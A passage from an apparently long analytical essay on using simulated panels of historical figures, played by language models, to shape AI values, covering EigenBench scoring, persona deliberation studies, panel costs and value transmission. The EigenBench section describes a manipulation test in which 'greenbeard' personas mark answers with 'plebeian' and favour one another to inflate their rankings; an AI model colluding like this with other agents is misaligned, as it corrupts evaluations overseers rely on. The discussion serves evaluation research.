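On moral questions, the training that makes chatbots polite may also be a shared influence on the panelists' answers. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns of what he calls alignment-induced consensus, in which models seem wise because they are trained to favour cautious language that acknowledges every side and recommends compromise. If the simulated Nightingale, Lenin and Socrates all recommend "a compassionate and balanced approach", they may agree because of how the company trained the model.

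### EigenBench and trust-weighted scoring

Trust-weighted scoring would improve on a plain vote if the designers could tell whose judgement deserves more weight. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses the panellists' judgements of one another to decide this. The method was designed to measure how well language models live up to a stated set of values, and each panellist is a language model, with or without a persona.

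1. The designers supply a constitution and a set of scenarios. One constitution has eight criteria for "universal kindness", and most scenarios are questions from the forum Reddit.
2. Two participants answer a scenario without knowing the criteria, or even that anyone will judge them.
3. A third participant reads the constitution, comments on each answer, and then picks the better one or declares a tie. It doesn't know who wrote them. It compares them in both orders, and if its preference reverses with the order, the result counts as a tie.
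4. A statistical model fits thousands of these comparisons. It gives each participant j a list of numbers, vⱼ, that describes how j answers, and gives each judge i a list, uᵢ, that describes what i looks for. The strength of j's answers in i's eyes is sᵢⱼ = exp(uᵢ · vⱼ), where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.
5. The strengths, with an adjustment for ties, become trust. Tᵢⱼ is the probability that judge i would pick j's answer as the best of all the participants' answers, so each judge's trust adds up to 1.
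6. Each participant's score is the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the judges who give it:

tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ Tᵢⱼ

The scores depend on one another, so a computer finds them by starting with equal scores and repeating the calculation until they stop changing.

Suppose Nightingale and Socrates each give the nineteenth-century physician 10 per cent of their trust, and he gives himself 40 per cent. A plain average would give him a score of 20 per cent. The weighted method gives him 14 per cent, because his rating of himself counts for less when the others trust him little. That is reasonable if he is a bad judge, but it also leaves him with less influence than he would have in a vote when he is the only one who sees the problem clearly.

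Chang and colleagues assume that participants who live up to a value are better at judging it in others. They admit this depends on the value, and may be true of kindness but not of plain speaking.

One of their experiments comes close to a panel of notable people. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the personas of 20 historical figures and scored them on kindness. Martin Luther King's persona was rated the kindest, and Lenin's and Nietzsche's the least kind. As judges, the personas ranged from secular to sacred, with Richard Feynman and Lenin at one end and Pope Francis at the other. So one model playing 20 people produced different interpretations of the same constitution. The experiment can't show whether the real Pope Francis would have judged the answers that way, and its result is a ranking of personas rather than a decision about what to do.

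In another experiment, five models each played five general personas, such as a utilitarian and a Taoist. The persona explained 79 per cent of the variation in scores for how kindly the models answered, and the underlying model explained 21 per cent. A model's own character therefore still has some effect on its answers when it plays a persona.

Chang and colleagues checked the method against seven people, including some of the researchers, who made the same comparisons. The average distance between two people's trust scores was 0.3133, and the average between a person's and a model's was 0.3130. They take this to mean that models approximate people about as well as people approximate each other. But their formula for the human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those zeros, the average distance between people is about 0.37, so the models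 were closer on average to the people than the people were to one another. That could happen if the models' judgements are close to the average person's, which is useful for some purposes but isn't what designers want from a panel of distinct individuals.

They also tested the method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, without giving it the answers. Fifteen models judged one another's choices, and the resulting ranking was 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the true one, out of a maximum of 105. This is good evidence that agreement can identify competence when a question has a right answer and the judges know something about it. It doesn't show that agreement can identify kindness, which has no answer key.

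The method is also open to manipulation. Biologists use the term "greenbeard" for a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them favour others who have it. Chang and colleagues created a greenbeard persona by instructing it to put the word "plebeian" in its answers and to prefer any answer containing it. They started with three ordinary personas and added up to five greenbeards, all played by GPT-4.1 Mini. The greenbeards' scores rose quickly as their number grew, while the ordinary personas' scores relative to one another hardly changed. The greenbeards sometimes ignored their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expect that more obedient ones would dominate the ranking once they formed a majority.

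A panel of notable people could contain a similar bloc by accident. If 30 of the 100 panellists are theologians from one tradition, they may recognise its vocabulary in one another's answers and score those answers highly.

### Agreement after deliberation

Deliberation might make agreement more informative, because panellists who hear each other's reasons can correct their mistakes. This works only if the simulated panellists respond to those reasons. Two recent experiments suggest they often don't, though neither simulated notable people from history.

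Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, first had personas of ordinary Koreans debate environmental and family policy in groups of six for three rounds. The discussions looked healthy. The personas answered one another and gave reasons for both sides, and between 35 and 50 per cent of them changed position. Jang and colleagues then ran the same personas in a "sealed monologue", where each one saw only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models tested, the groups ended up with nearly the same positions as they had after debating, which suggests that the personas' changes of position were mostly not due to what the others said.

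Jang and colleagues then compared simulations with a real event, a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the citizens at the start, after they had studied the issue, and after three days of discussion. For each of six models, the researchers built 498 personas from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The personas read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

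| Stage | Real panel | GPT-6-luna | Qwen-3.8-flash | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57.0 | 69.5 | 89.0 | 28.7–89.0 |
| After information | 59.3 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 34.0–63.3 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 30.6–49.1 |

The real discussion hardly changed the overall result. The simulated one moved some models by 18 points, and all six ended with a majority against the reactors. This was a wrong prediction of what the citizens would decide, although a designer might have taken agreement among six models from four companies as strong evidence.

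All six models gave the real outcome when Jang and colleagues asked them without a persona, so missing information wasn't the problem. The personas also responded oddly to the source of an argument. When the researchers presented an argument against a persona's position as the persona's own earlier statement, between 81 and 93 per cent of personas switched sides. When they attributed the same argument to another participant, fewer switched than when they gave no source.

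The comparison is limited because the real citizens heard experts and had moderators, and each persona was built from only five facts. Richer personas might do better, but making them more varied won't necessarily help. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), personas based on people's survey answers started out more varied than real groups. Discussion then brought them closer on which considerations mattered but not on what to do, the reverse of what happens among people.

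In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) found the opposite problem, that personas wouldn't change their minds. He recreated the jury in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, where one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of murder. Each of the 12 personas had its character's occupation, biases, way of speaking and main arguments. Of the 18 runs, 17 ended without a unanimous verdict and one ended in acquittal.

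GPT-4o jurors changed about one vote per run, even with instructions to keep an open mind. Llama-4-Scout jurors averaged two changes, and the open-minded instruction raised that to six. The only acquittal came from Llama when the personas had no assigned starting vote. Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o was more rigid because its developers trained it more heavily on human feedback. Three runs per condition on two models that differ in many other ways are too little evidence for that. The film also isn't a record of a real jury, so failing to follow its plot doesn't prove that the personas reasoned badly.

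Jang and colleagues' experiments suggest a simpler explanation for some of this rigidity. When they restated each persona's starting position in one line, far fewer personas changed sides. Most of Ersoz's jurors had a starting vote written into their personas, and all of them had a list of arguments to make. A panel's designers can therefore produce movement or deadlock by changing the instructions, without changing the quality of anyone's reasons. Before they treat agreement after deliberation as evidence, they should run the sealed monologue too. If the personas reach the same agreement without hearing each other, the deliberation contributed nothing to it.

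### Errors that nearly everyone shares

Even perfect simulations of independent-minded people could agree on something terrible. Hendrycks's imagined AI from the 1960s is one example, and Freedman gives a similar one set in 1956.

Doctors have reversed their consensus on the hospital's question. In the early 1960s most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, and by the late 1970s nearly all preferred to tell them. A panel of eminent doctors from 1960 would have reached a two-thirds majority for not telling patients. If the present view is right, these doctors were worse than chance on this question, and the jury theorem implies that a larger panel would have been even more likely to get it wrong.

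Condorcet's own views illustrate the problem. In 1790 he argued that women should have the same political rights as men, and a panel of his notable contemporaries would have outvoted him by a huge margin. Adding panellists from earlier centuries wouldn't have changed the result, since most people who left writings before 1800 would have voted the same way.

Freedman's remedy is to keep replacing the jury as values change. Developers collect preferences from a small number of new people and add reward models for them, without retraining the whole system. In Freedman's simulated test juries, both groups of sixteenth-century jurors, traditionalists and reformers, give equality a negative weight on average, while most of the twenty-first-century jurors give it a large positive one. Changing the jurors could therefore produce a jury that defends equality, which no voting rule could have done with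 the sixteenth-century jurors.

Updating the jury keeps a system from falling behind its society. It doesn't help the system recognise an error that the society hasn't yet noticed. Freedman says the method follows changes in values in any direction. If people became crueller, the updated jury would too.

Idealisation would probably correct shared errors that rest on false beliefs, but not those that rest on indifference to some group of people. Designers can at least record the minority's reasons along with the vote, so that a later reader can find the argument of a dissenter like Condorcet in a panel that voted 99 to 1.

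### A majority against a minority

A vote can be unjust even when the voters judge their own interests correctly. Suppose the hospital could save money for most of its patients by no longer providing interpreters, and 80 of the 100 panellists approve. The vote may accurately record what suits people who speak the national language. Neuman points out that strong support for a discriminatory policy doesn't make it just. The jury theorem gives no reason to follow the 80 either, because it applies to people trying to answer the same question, not to people each voting for what benefits them.

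A stricter rule protects a minority only if the minority is on the panel. Under unanimity, one panellist who needed an interpreter could block the cut, but if the designers chose nobody like that, the cut could pass 100 to 0. Unanimity also gives every other panellist a veto, so if the hospital had never provided interpreters, a single opponent could stop it from starting. Trust-weighted scoring could further weaken an outnumbered minority, since members of the majority might trust one another more and so reduce the minority's weight.

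Designers could instead set certain protections that the panel cannot overrule, such as a patient's right to the means to understand their treatment. This is probably the best safeguard, but some of the system's most important values would then come from the designers rather than the panel.

### Agreement as a limit on harm

Defenders of simulated panels can accept most of these objections and still argue that agreement among very different people may show that an action isn't a disaster, even if it may not show that the action is right. A plan that Nightingale, Socrates, a Buddhist monk and a trade unionist all accept is unlikely to be horrifying from most human points of view. Yudkowsky similarly made it easier for CEV to rule out a narrow kind of future than to steer humanity into one.

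The claim is plausible, and stronger than an appeal to the majority. It requires only that at least one panellist will notice a terrible action, not that the panellists know the best one. If each panellist overlooked a disastrous action one time in five, and their errors were independent, all ten would overlook it about one time in ten million. Freedman makes a related argument that it would be hard for a system in training to exploit a flaw in one juror without losing the support of the others.

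Correlation weakens this argument as well. If all ten panellists overlook the same disasters, the chance stays at one in five. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect those errors. Freedman's jurors are also less independent than they look. Their reward models are different weightings of the same few underlying functions, so a flaw in one function could affect every juror. A panel meant to catch disasters therefore needs different underlying models, and probably some living people, more than it needs another 900 personas.

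The argument also assumes that doing nothing is safe. This is often true when an AI system proposes something drastic and irreversible, so requiring a large majority of a panel to approve such actions could be worthwhile even if the panel's moral judgement is ordinary. It is less true in the hospital example, where the same requirement leaves the patient uninformed even though 62 of the 100 panellists want the system to tell her.

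## What a panel costs to run

If an AI system needs a panel's approval before it acts, each request costs money and makes the system wait. One question costs little, but the bill grows quickly if the panellists discuss their answers or the system consults them all day.

Companies that rent out language models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Each token the model reads has one price, p_in, and each token it writes has a higher price, p_out. If N panellists each read r tokens and write w tokens, one question costs

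C₁ = N × (r × p_in + w × p_out)

Suppose each of the hospital's simulated panellists reads 2,000 tokens, enough for a short persona and the question, and writes 500, enough for a vote and a few paragraphs of reasons. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, each panellist costs 0.8 cents for reading and 1 cent for writing, so a question costs $1.80 with a panel of 100 and $18 with 1,000.

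The cost depends heavily on the model. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and 10 cents and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna. The same 100 panellists would cost $4.50 a question with Astra and 4.5 cents with Luna. Adding 50,000 tokens of the person's letters to each persona would raise the cost with Opus 5.5 from $1.80 to $21.80. Many models also reason at length before they answer, and companies usually charge for reasoning at the same rate as written tokens. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning per panellist, the panel with short personas would cost $11.80 a question on Opus 5.5.

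### The price of discussion

Suppose the panel holds a second round, in which each panellist rereads the question, reads everyone else's statement and answers again. That round costs

C₂ = N × ((r + (N − 1) × w) × p_in + w × p_out)

| At Opus 5.5's prices | 100 panellists | 1,000 panellists |
|---|---|---|
| First round | $1.80 | $18 |
| Second round | $21.60 | $2,016 |
| A million questions, first round only | $1.8 million | $18 million |
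| A million questions, both rounds | $23.4 million | $2.03 billion |

A panel ten times as large costs 93 times as much in the second round, because there are ten times as many panellists and each has ten times as many statements to read. For $2,016 the hospital could pay 100 real people $20 each. If the simulations' errors are correlated, the extra 900 would add very little information, since the effective panel size would hardly change.

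Some companies charge more for long prompts. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a doubled input price for prompts over 272,000 tokens. Each of the 1,000 panellists would read about 500,000 tokens in the second round, so that round would cost about $10,000 with Astra.

Further rounds cost at least as much as the second. The formula in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) covers debates in which participants read only the previous round's statements, so each extra round adds about the same amount. If they reread the whole transcript each round, the cost also grows with the square of the number of rounds, as *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows. For 100 panellists over five rounds, reading one another's statements would cost about $80 if they read only the previous round and about $200 if they reread the whole transcript.

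Measurements of much smaller debates confirm that most of the cost comes from reading. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), three-round debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as models that checked their own work alone. In one test, a debate used 23,816 tokens per problem, of which the models read 20,432. A single model allowed to write ten times as much while checking its own answer was at least as accurate as a full debate and cost much less.

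*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with a majority vote among nine independent answers, using 23 small models. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and was no more accurate. These tests used maths and general-knowledge questions, so they don't show whether debate improves moral judgement. But they suggest designers should compare a panel that debates with a plain vote before choosing debate.

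Too much reading can also make the answers worse. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out that when each participant has a fixed token budget, reading leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. Suppose each panellist gets 10,000 tokens. In a group of ten, the question and the other statements take up 6,500, leaving 3,500 for reasoning. In a group of 17, they take up all 10,000, and the panellist can't answer.

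Almost any research team can afford to run small debates. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) ran debates of up to five rounds on eight sets of questions, one of them about ethical judgement, for about $38 to $50 in fees. That excludes the cost of the researchers' own hardware, which ran some of the models.

### Waiting for an answer

All 100 panellists can answer at once, so a larger panel needn't be slower, but a new round can't start until the slowest panellist has finished the previous one. If a statement takes ten seconds to write, two rounds take at least 20. A patient asking about her diagnosis may not mind that delay, but if a system carries out 200 small steps for a doctor, with a panel check before each one, the checks would add more than an hour. Anthropic sells a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price.

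In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, answering a set of problems (usually 100) took an average of five minutes when a model worked alone, 20 minutes with debate, and 25 minutes when the debaters had personas. Sequential methods are even slower. In Ouwerx and colleagues' 100-delegate automated parliament, the 99 rewrites of each answer would take more than 16 minutes at ten seconds each. The 9,900 rewrites across all 100 answers would cost about $200 at Opus 5.5's prices, excluding the cost of having delegates score the results.

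### Asking fewer panellists

Designers can put each question to a random sample of the panel. Eleven panellists cost about 20 cents. But if the full panel would split 62 to 38, a random 11 will reach the opposite majority 19 per cent of the time. With 31 panellists, the risk falls to about 5 per cent and the price rises to 56 cents. Sampling is much safer on lopsided questions. If 90 of the 100 agree, a random 11 will contradict them only about once in 15,000 attempts. But if only one panellist has noticed that a plan would harm patients who need interpreters, a random 11 will leave that panellist out 89 per cent of the time.

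Designers can also question the panellists in random order and stop once the remaining votes can't change the result. Under a majority rule, a question that splits the panel 90 to 10 takes about 57 votes on average, and one that splits it 62 to 38 takes about 82. This is somewhat slower than questioning all the panellists at once, and the designers never hear some of the dissenters' reasons.

Debate systems often stop before the result is certain. *SVR-MAD* (2026) describes six models that debate for at most two rounds. They skip the debate if all six agree at the start, and can end it after one round if at least five agree. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a debate between two models that ends when they keep swapping answers or when neither changes its answer. Adding more debaters gave similar accuracy but took much more computation. On a moral question, a deadlock may be a panel's most useful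 result, so designers should record it when a debate ends that way.

Designers could save more by using the full panel only for contested questions. Suppose 11 panellists answer every question, and one question in ten goes on to all 100 for two rounds. The average cost per question falls from $23.40 to about $2.54. The danger is that some mistakes cause no disagreement. Kohli's nine models were sometimes wrong when they were unanimous. If the panellists were doctors from 1960, the first 11 might all agree on saying nothing, and the hospital's question would then never reach the others.

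### Reading less

Prompt caching lets a company store text that a model has already processed and charge less to reuse it. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 5 per cent of the usual reading price for stored text. For the panel with 50,000 tokens of letters per persona, this would cut the cost of a question from $21.80 to $2.80. Storing the letters would first cost $25 for five minutes or $40 for an hour, so caching suits a hospital that asks questions all day better than one that asks a few each week.

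Caching can also make discussion cheaper. If every prompt in the second round starts with the same statements in the same order, the company can cache them once, and the round costs about $3 for 100 panellists and $120 for 1,000. But cached text has to come at the start of a prompt, so the designers can't also start each prompt with a cached persona. Using the same order for everyone is also risky, because if a model gives more weight to whatever it reads first, all the panellists will lean the same way.

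Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait. The discount suits a panel that produces training data, but not one that has to approve actions as they come up.

Summaries stop the cost from growing with the square of the panel's size. If a model condenses all the statements into 2,000 tokens, the second round costs about $3 for 100 panellists and $28 for 1,000, including the summary. But the panellists then see only the arguments that the summary includes. An unusual objection is easy to lose, just as limited government disappeared when a model merged the conservative constitution with the liberal one. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* proposes compressing the transcript into images instead, and claims this reduces token use by more than 90 per cent.

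Splitting the panel into groups of ten would cost $3.60 for 100 panellists and $36 for 1,000, since each panellist would read only nine other statements. But a good argument would stay in the group where somebody made it. *SVR-MAD* compares its results with those of GroupDebate, an earlier method that passes final answers between groups. With that method, panellists would learn what other groups had decided but not why.

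### Distillation

Distillation saves the most, because the panel doesn't have to run once training is finished. The designers might put 50,000 questions to the 100 panellists, at $1.80 per question, and train a single model to reproduce the verdicts. That would cost $90,000, plus the cost of training. After that, one model would answer each question instead of 100. A million questions would cost about $18,000 at the same prices, compared with $1.8 million for the panel.

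The distilled model gives a verdict without a record of who disagreed and why. Its verdicts on cases unlike its training examples are guesses, and it may pick up unintended values. The designers must also retrain it whenever they change the panel. They may need a model they can run themselves, since OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which no longer accepts new users.

### Whether prices are falling

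If prices fall fast enough, designers may not need these savings. But a lower price per token doesn't help if newer models use more tokens for the same work. *Token Arena* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the cost of each correct answer:

C = p × T / A

where p is the price per token, T is the number of tokens the model uses on a task, and A is the share of tasks it gets right. For example, a model that charges $1 per million tokens, uses 6,000 per task and is right 60 per cent of the time costs 1 cent per correct answer. A model that charges twice as much per token, but uses only 2,000 and is right 80 per cent of the time, costs half a cent. Moral questions have no answer key, so designers can't measure A for them. They could instead use how often each simulation matches a living panellist.

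Estimates of how fast the price per token is falling differ widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the price for the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline of about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The decline came entirely from better models arriving at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. From January to July 2026, the price at a given quality didn't fall.

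The cost of a completed task seems to have fallen faster, though the evidence conflicts. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on standard tests. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI prices were falling thirteenfold a year. Zhu's data neither establish a fall in cost per task nor rule out Epoch's estimate. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from mid-2026, and applied it to every earlier month. Zhu's series also included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the most cost-effective.

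Gundlach et al. and Epoch track the price of the cheapest models that reach a given level of performance, whereas Zhu tracks posted prices across the market. The hospital could switch to the cheapest adequate model, so the estimates of faster price declines are probably closer to what it would pay. But a high test score doesn't guarantee that a model simulates Nightingale well, and the designers would have to recheck the fidelity of all 100 panellists after each switch.

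A $1.80 question would cost 39 cents after three years if prices fell by 40 per cent a year, and about a fifth of a cent if they fell tenfold a year. The hospital's bill might rise, though, if it always wanted the newest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning.

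### Simulations that might be people

All these prices are for language models with personas. The simulations that Yudkowsky imagined for CEV, which would reflect for years before answering, would cost far more. If a year of thought were only an inner monologue of 200 tokens a minute for 16 hours a day, it would come to about 70 million tokens, or $1,400 per panellist at Opus 5.5's prices. Asking 100 panellists one question would then cost about $140,000, not counting any rereading of earlier thoughts. Simulating a whole mind would presumably cost much more.

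Simulating a panel might also be morally wrong. Yudkowsky argues that an AI looking for the most accurate model of a person may end up with one so detailed that it is a person. To predict everything Florence Nightingale would say, a model would have to predict what she would say about her own consciousness. If asked whether it was conscious, it would say yes, for much the same reason she would. The model could be a person even if it wasn't Nightingale. An AI might create billions of these models and discard the ones that predicted badly, which would kill them if they were people.

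A panel could also create them in large numbers. Asking 100 panellists a million questions each takes 100 million runs, and each run ends when the panellist has answered.

One reply is that a simulation contains only abstractions and so can't be conscious. Yudkowsky says this would be convenient but asks how anyone could know it. He wants a test, which he calls a nonperson predicate, that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 would prove that something is not a person. He admits he has one only for trivial cases. A table of Nightingale's recorded opinions is clearly not a person, but a simulation that reflects for 50 years might be.

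The argument is weaker for the personas that designers can build now. Even Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations often got people's answers wrong. A model can also predict someone's vote from general patterns, as a pollster does, without reproducing that person's thinking. These points don't settle the separate question of whether the underlying language model has experiences of its own. The moral risk will increase if designers make their simulations more accurate by modelling people's minds in more detail.

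Even if a simulation were a person, the designers might not have to end its life. They could save its state and resume it later, which would be more like sleep than death, but only if somebody kept the files and did resume it. A living panellist, unlike a dead one, might agree in advance to short-lived copies, though a copy could change its mind once it existed.

Some people would accept the risk because so much depends on the answers. One forum user suggested simulating thousands or even millions of civilisations to see what philosophical conclusions they reached, arguing that this would use few resources compared with the entire universe's worth that a philosophical mistake could waste. If Yudkowsky is right about detailed models, such a project could create and end more lives than there have been in human history. He accepts that someone might argue the future outweighs such deaths, but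 insists they would still be a terrible wrong. A hospital deciding what to tell a patient doesn't need to take that risk, because it can use cruder simulations or ask living people.

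## How the choice of people carries values into the system

Designers who choose a panel also choose many of the values their system will act on, including some they didn't intend. These values pass from the panellists into the finished system in a process called value transmission. Votes are the obvious route, but values also pass through the panellists' arguments, the designers' questions, the model that plays the panellists, and the training that turns verdicts into behaviour.

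### Votes

Suppose the hospital's 100 panellists come from two traditions that disagree about whether the system should tell the patient that she is dying. In the first tradition, 80 per cent of people think it should, and in the second, 20 per cent do. A panel with 70 members from the first tradition and 30 from the second gives 56 + 6 = 62 votes for telling her. With the group sizes swapped, it gives 24 + 14 = 38. The majority changes even if every simulation is perfect and nobody changes their mind.

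If a share a of one group and a share b of another favour an action, moving m seats from the first group to the second reduces the votes for the action by m(a − b). Here the reduction is 40 × 0.6 = 24 votes. If support in the two groups differed by only five percentage points, the same swap would change two votes. Who sits on a panel therefore matters most on questions that divide the groups, which are also the questions designers are most likely to put to a panel.

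An experiment with ordinary people fits this pattern. The system in *Jury Learning* (2022) predicts how individual raters would score a social media comment for toxicity, and lets a user choose the make-up of a simulated jury of 12. Sixteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors in the original data. On average, their juries reversed a standard classifier's decision on 13.6 per cent of comments. Pairs of human raters disagreed about those comments 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for the other comments. But the standard classifier was a different and less accurate model, so some of the reversals probably had nothing to do with who was on the jury.

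*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that differences between raters can carry over into models trained on their ratings. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related subjects, then trained seven models on the ratings of one group at a time. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and the models trained on men's ratings wrote slightly more toxic answers, by 0.035 on the researchers' scale.

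The rule for combining ratings had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority verdicts and 0.039 for unanimous ratings alone. Raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers, so the unanimous set was presumably much smaller, which may be most of the reason it had less effect. A designer who trains a system only on what all the panellists agree on would face the same shortage of data.

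### Arguments

A panellist can also influence the result by changing how the others vote. Hazem Zohny tested this in *Simulating Ethics* with ADEPT, a program that runs debates between personas. Most of the personas represent ethical theories or professions, and none represents a notable person.

In the scenario, an English health authority has 32 ventilators for 58 patients. The personas choose between four rules:

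1. Give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess everyone every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if its user gets worse.
2. Rank patients by their chance of survival and settle ties for the last ventilator by lottery, with an extra ticket for people from deprived areas and health service staff.
3. Allocate once by chance of survival, and never take a ventilator away to give it to someone else.
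4. Follow the first rule, but add points for essential workers.

In each debate, OpenAI's o3 model played six personas, who made opening statements, answered one another and voted in secret. For the second debate, Zohny replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist focused on relationships and vulnerability with a deontologist and a legal adviser.

| Persona | Vote in first debate | Vote in second debate |
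|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess and move | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Reassess and move | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | Allocate once |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery for ties | Absent |
| Care ethicist | Lottery for ties | Absent |
| Deontologist | Absent | Allocate once |
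| Legal adviser | Absent | Lottery for ties |

The lottery won by four votes to two in both debates, but only the disability-rights advocate supported it both times. The paper's abstract reports four changed positions among the personas who stayed, but the table shows three changed votes.

The consequentialist persona first estimated that reassessing patients would save six to nine more people. In the second debate, it subtracted the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and staff resignations, and concluded that the lottery was better. Zohny found this reasoning "adaptively convenient" because the persona never explained where the new figures came from.

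Zohny writes in *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the experiment, that the nurse switched votes once the legal adviser had explained the consequences of removing a ventilator. The paper is rightly more cautious, since the reasons it quotes from the nurse are about the bond with the patient, not the law. The care ethicist had made a similar argument in the first debate, when the nurse voted the other way.

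One pair of runs can show that two panels may reach the same verdict through different coalitions, but not that the new members caused the changes. Zohny ran each debate once, at a setting that makes the model's answers partly random, so some votes might have changed if he had repeated the first debate with the same panel. If each of the four personas on both panels had an even chance of voting differently on any rerun, three or more would do so about 31 per cent of the time. The real chance may be much lower, and twenty runs of each panel would give a good idea of it.

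If arguments do change votes, false ones may too. The care ethicist supported its claims with citations that turned out to be wrong, and ADEPT had no way to check them. On a panel of notable people, one confident persona with an invented statistic could influence many of the others, and the vote tally wouldn't show where their confidence came from.

### Questions

Panellists can vote only on the options the designers give them. In the first ADEPT debate, two panellists made proposals that were not on the ballot. The disability-rights advocate disliked all four rules and wanted different survival scores and a much larger role for the lottery. The nurse wanted a trial of five to seven days on the ventilator before any reassessment.

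The wording of the ballot may also have affected the result. Several personas preferred the lottery because they assumed it banned taking ventilators away from patients, but the text of that rule doesn't mention withdrawal. The hospital's designers have similar power when they decide whether the ballot includes the option of asking the patient how much she wants to know.

A missing subject is harder to notice than a missing option. If the designers ask the panel thousands of questions about honesty and none about interpreters, the trained system will treat patients who need interpreters according to whatever it learned elsewhere. Zohny suggests letting personas propose amendments and new options, which would give them some control over the agenda, but he hasn't tested this.

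Designers must also decide whether to ask what a person would choose or what would be best for that person. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two using 100 invented American voters. In the "delegate" version, a model predicted each voter's choice on a policy. In the "trustee" version, the model judged how well a yes or a no would serve the voter over time. One method had it give a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods and added them up:

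U = Σ αᵗuₜ

where uₜ is the score for period t, counted from 0 to 5, and α sets how much the future matters. The model votes yes if yes has the higher total. Suppose yes scores 40 in the first period and 70 in the other five, while no scores 60 throughout. With α at 0.1, no wins by about 67 to 48. With α at 1, yes wins by 390 to 360.

On policies that divide experts, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default answer, the one it gave when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with the default rose from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

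Designers who try to idealise a panel by asking a simulated Nightingale what she would want on reflection may replace her opinion with the model's. Fulay and colleagues can't say whether real voters would have changed their views in the same way after more thought, because the voters were invented. The trustee versions also moved towards expert opinion on subjects such as climate change, but the models' defaults already matched expert opinion there, so this doesn't show that the trustee method finds better answers when the default is wrong.

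### The model that plays the panel

A model's leanings can affect personas even when the question isn't about long-term interests. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave models demographic profiles and asked them to rate texts. The profiles shifted all of a model's ratings in one direction, which had no reliable connection to the group in the profile. Before the profiles were added, the models rated texts as less polite than people did (0.38 on average against 0.58), so a general upward shift brought them closer to the human ratings. For offensiveness, an upward shift made them less accurate. A persona may therefore pass a fidelity test because the model's ratings happened to shift towards the human ones.

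The model's leaning could hide the effect of who is on the panel. Suppose each of the hospital's simulated panellists gives the model's own answer one time in four, and the model always favours telling the patient. The panel with 62 real supporters then produces 71 or 72 votes for telling her, enough for two-thirds. The panel with only 38 real supporters produces 53 or 54, a majority. The model's leaning has reversed the second panel's verdict, but designers who compared the two panels might conclude that the result doesn't depend on who is on them.

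Zohny acknowledges that something like this could explain why both his panels chose the lottery. He could check this by asking o3 to choose without a persona and repeating the debates on another company's model.

### Training and new situations

If the designers distil the panel into a single model, that model will meet cases the panel never considered. Whether it acts on the panellists' wider values in those cases depends on how training generalises.

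Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested this with ethical theories in place of people. They wrote one constitution each for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and a fourth, "subordinate" one for an AI that leaves all its goals to humans. A large model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite harmful answers. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The rewritten answers covered every sort of harm for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others.

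Before this training, more than 90 per cent of the small model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Even the least successful narrowly trained copy lowered that share by about 56 percentage points, and the copies also improved on kinds of harm that the researchers had removed from their training data.

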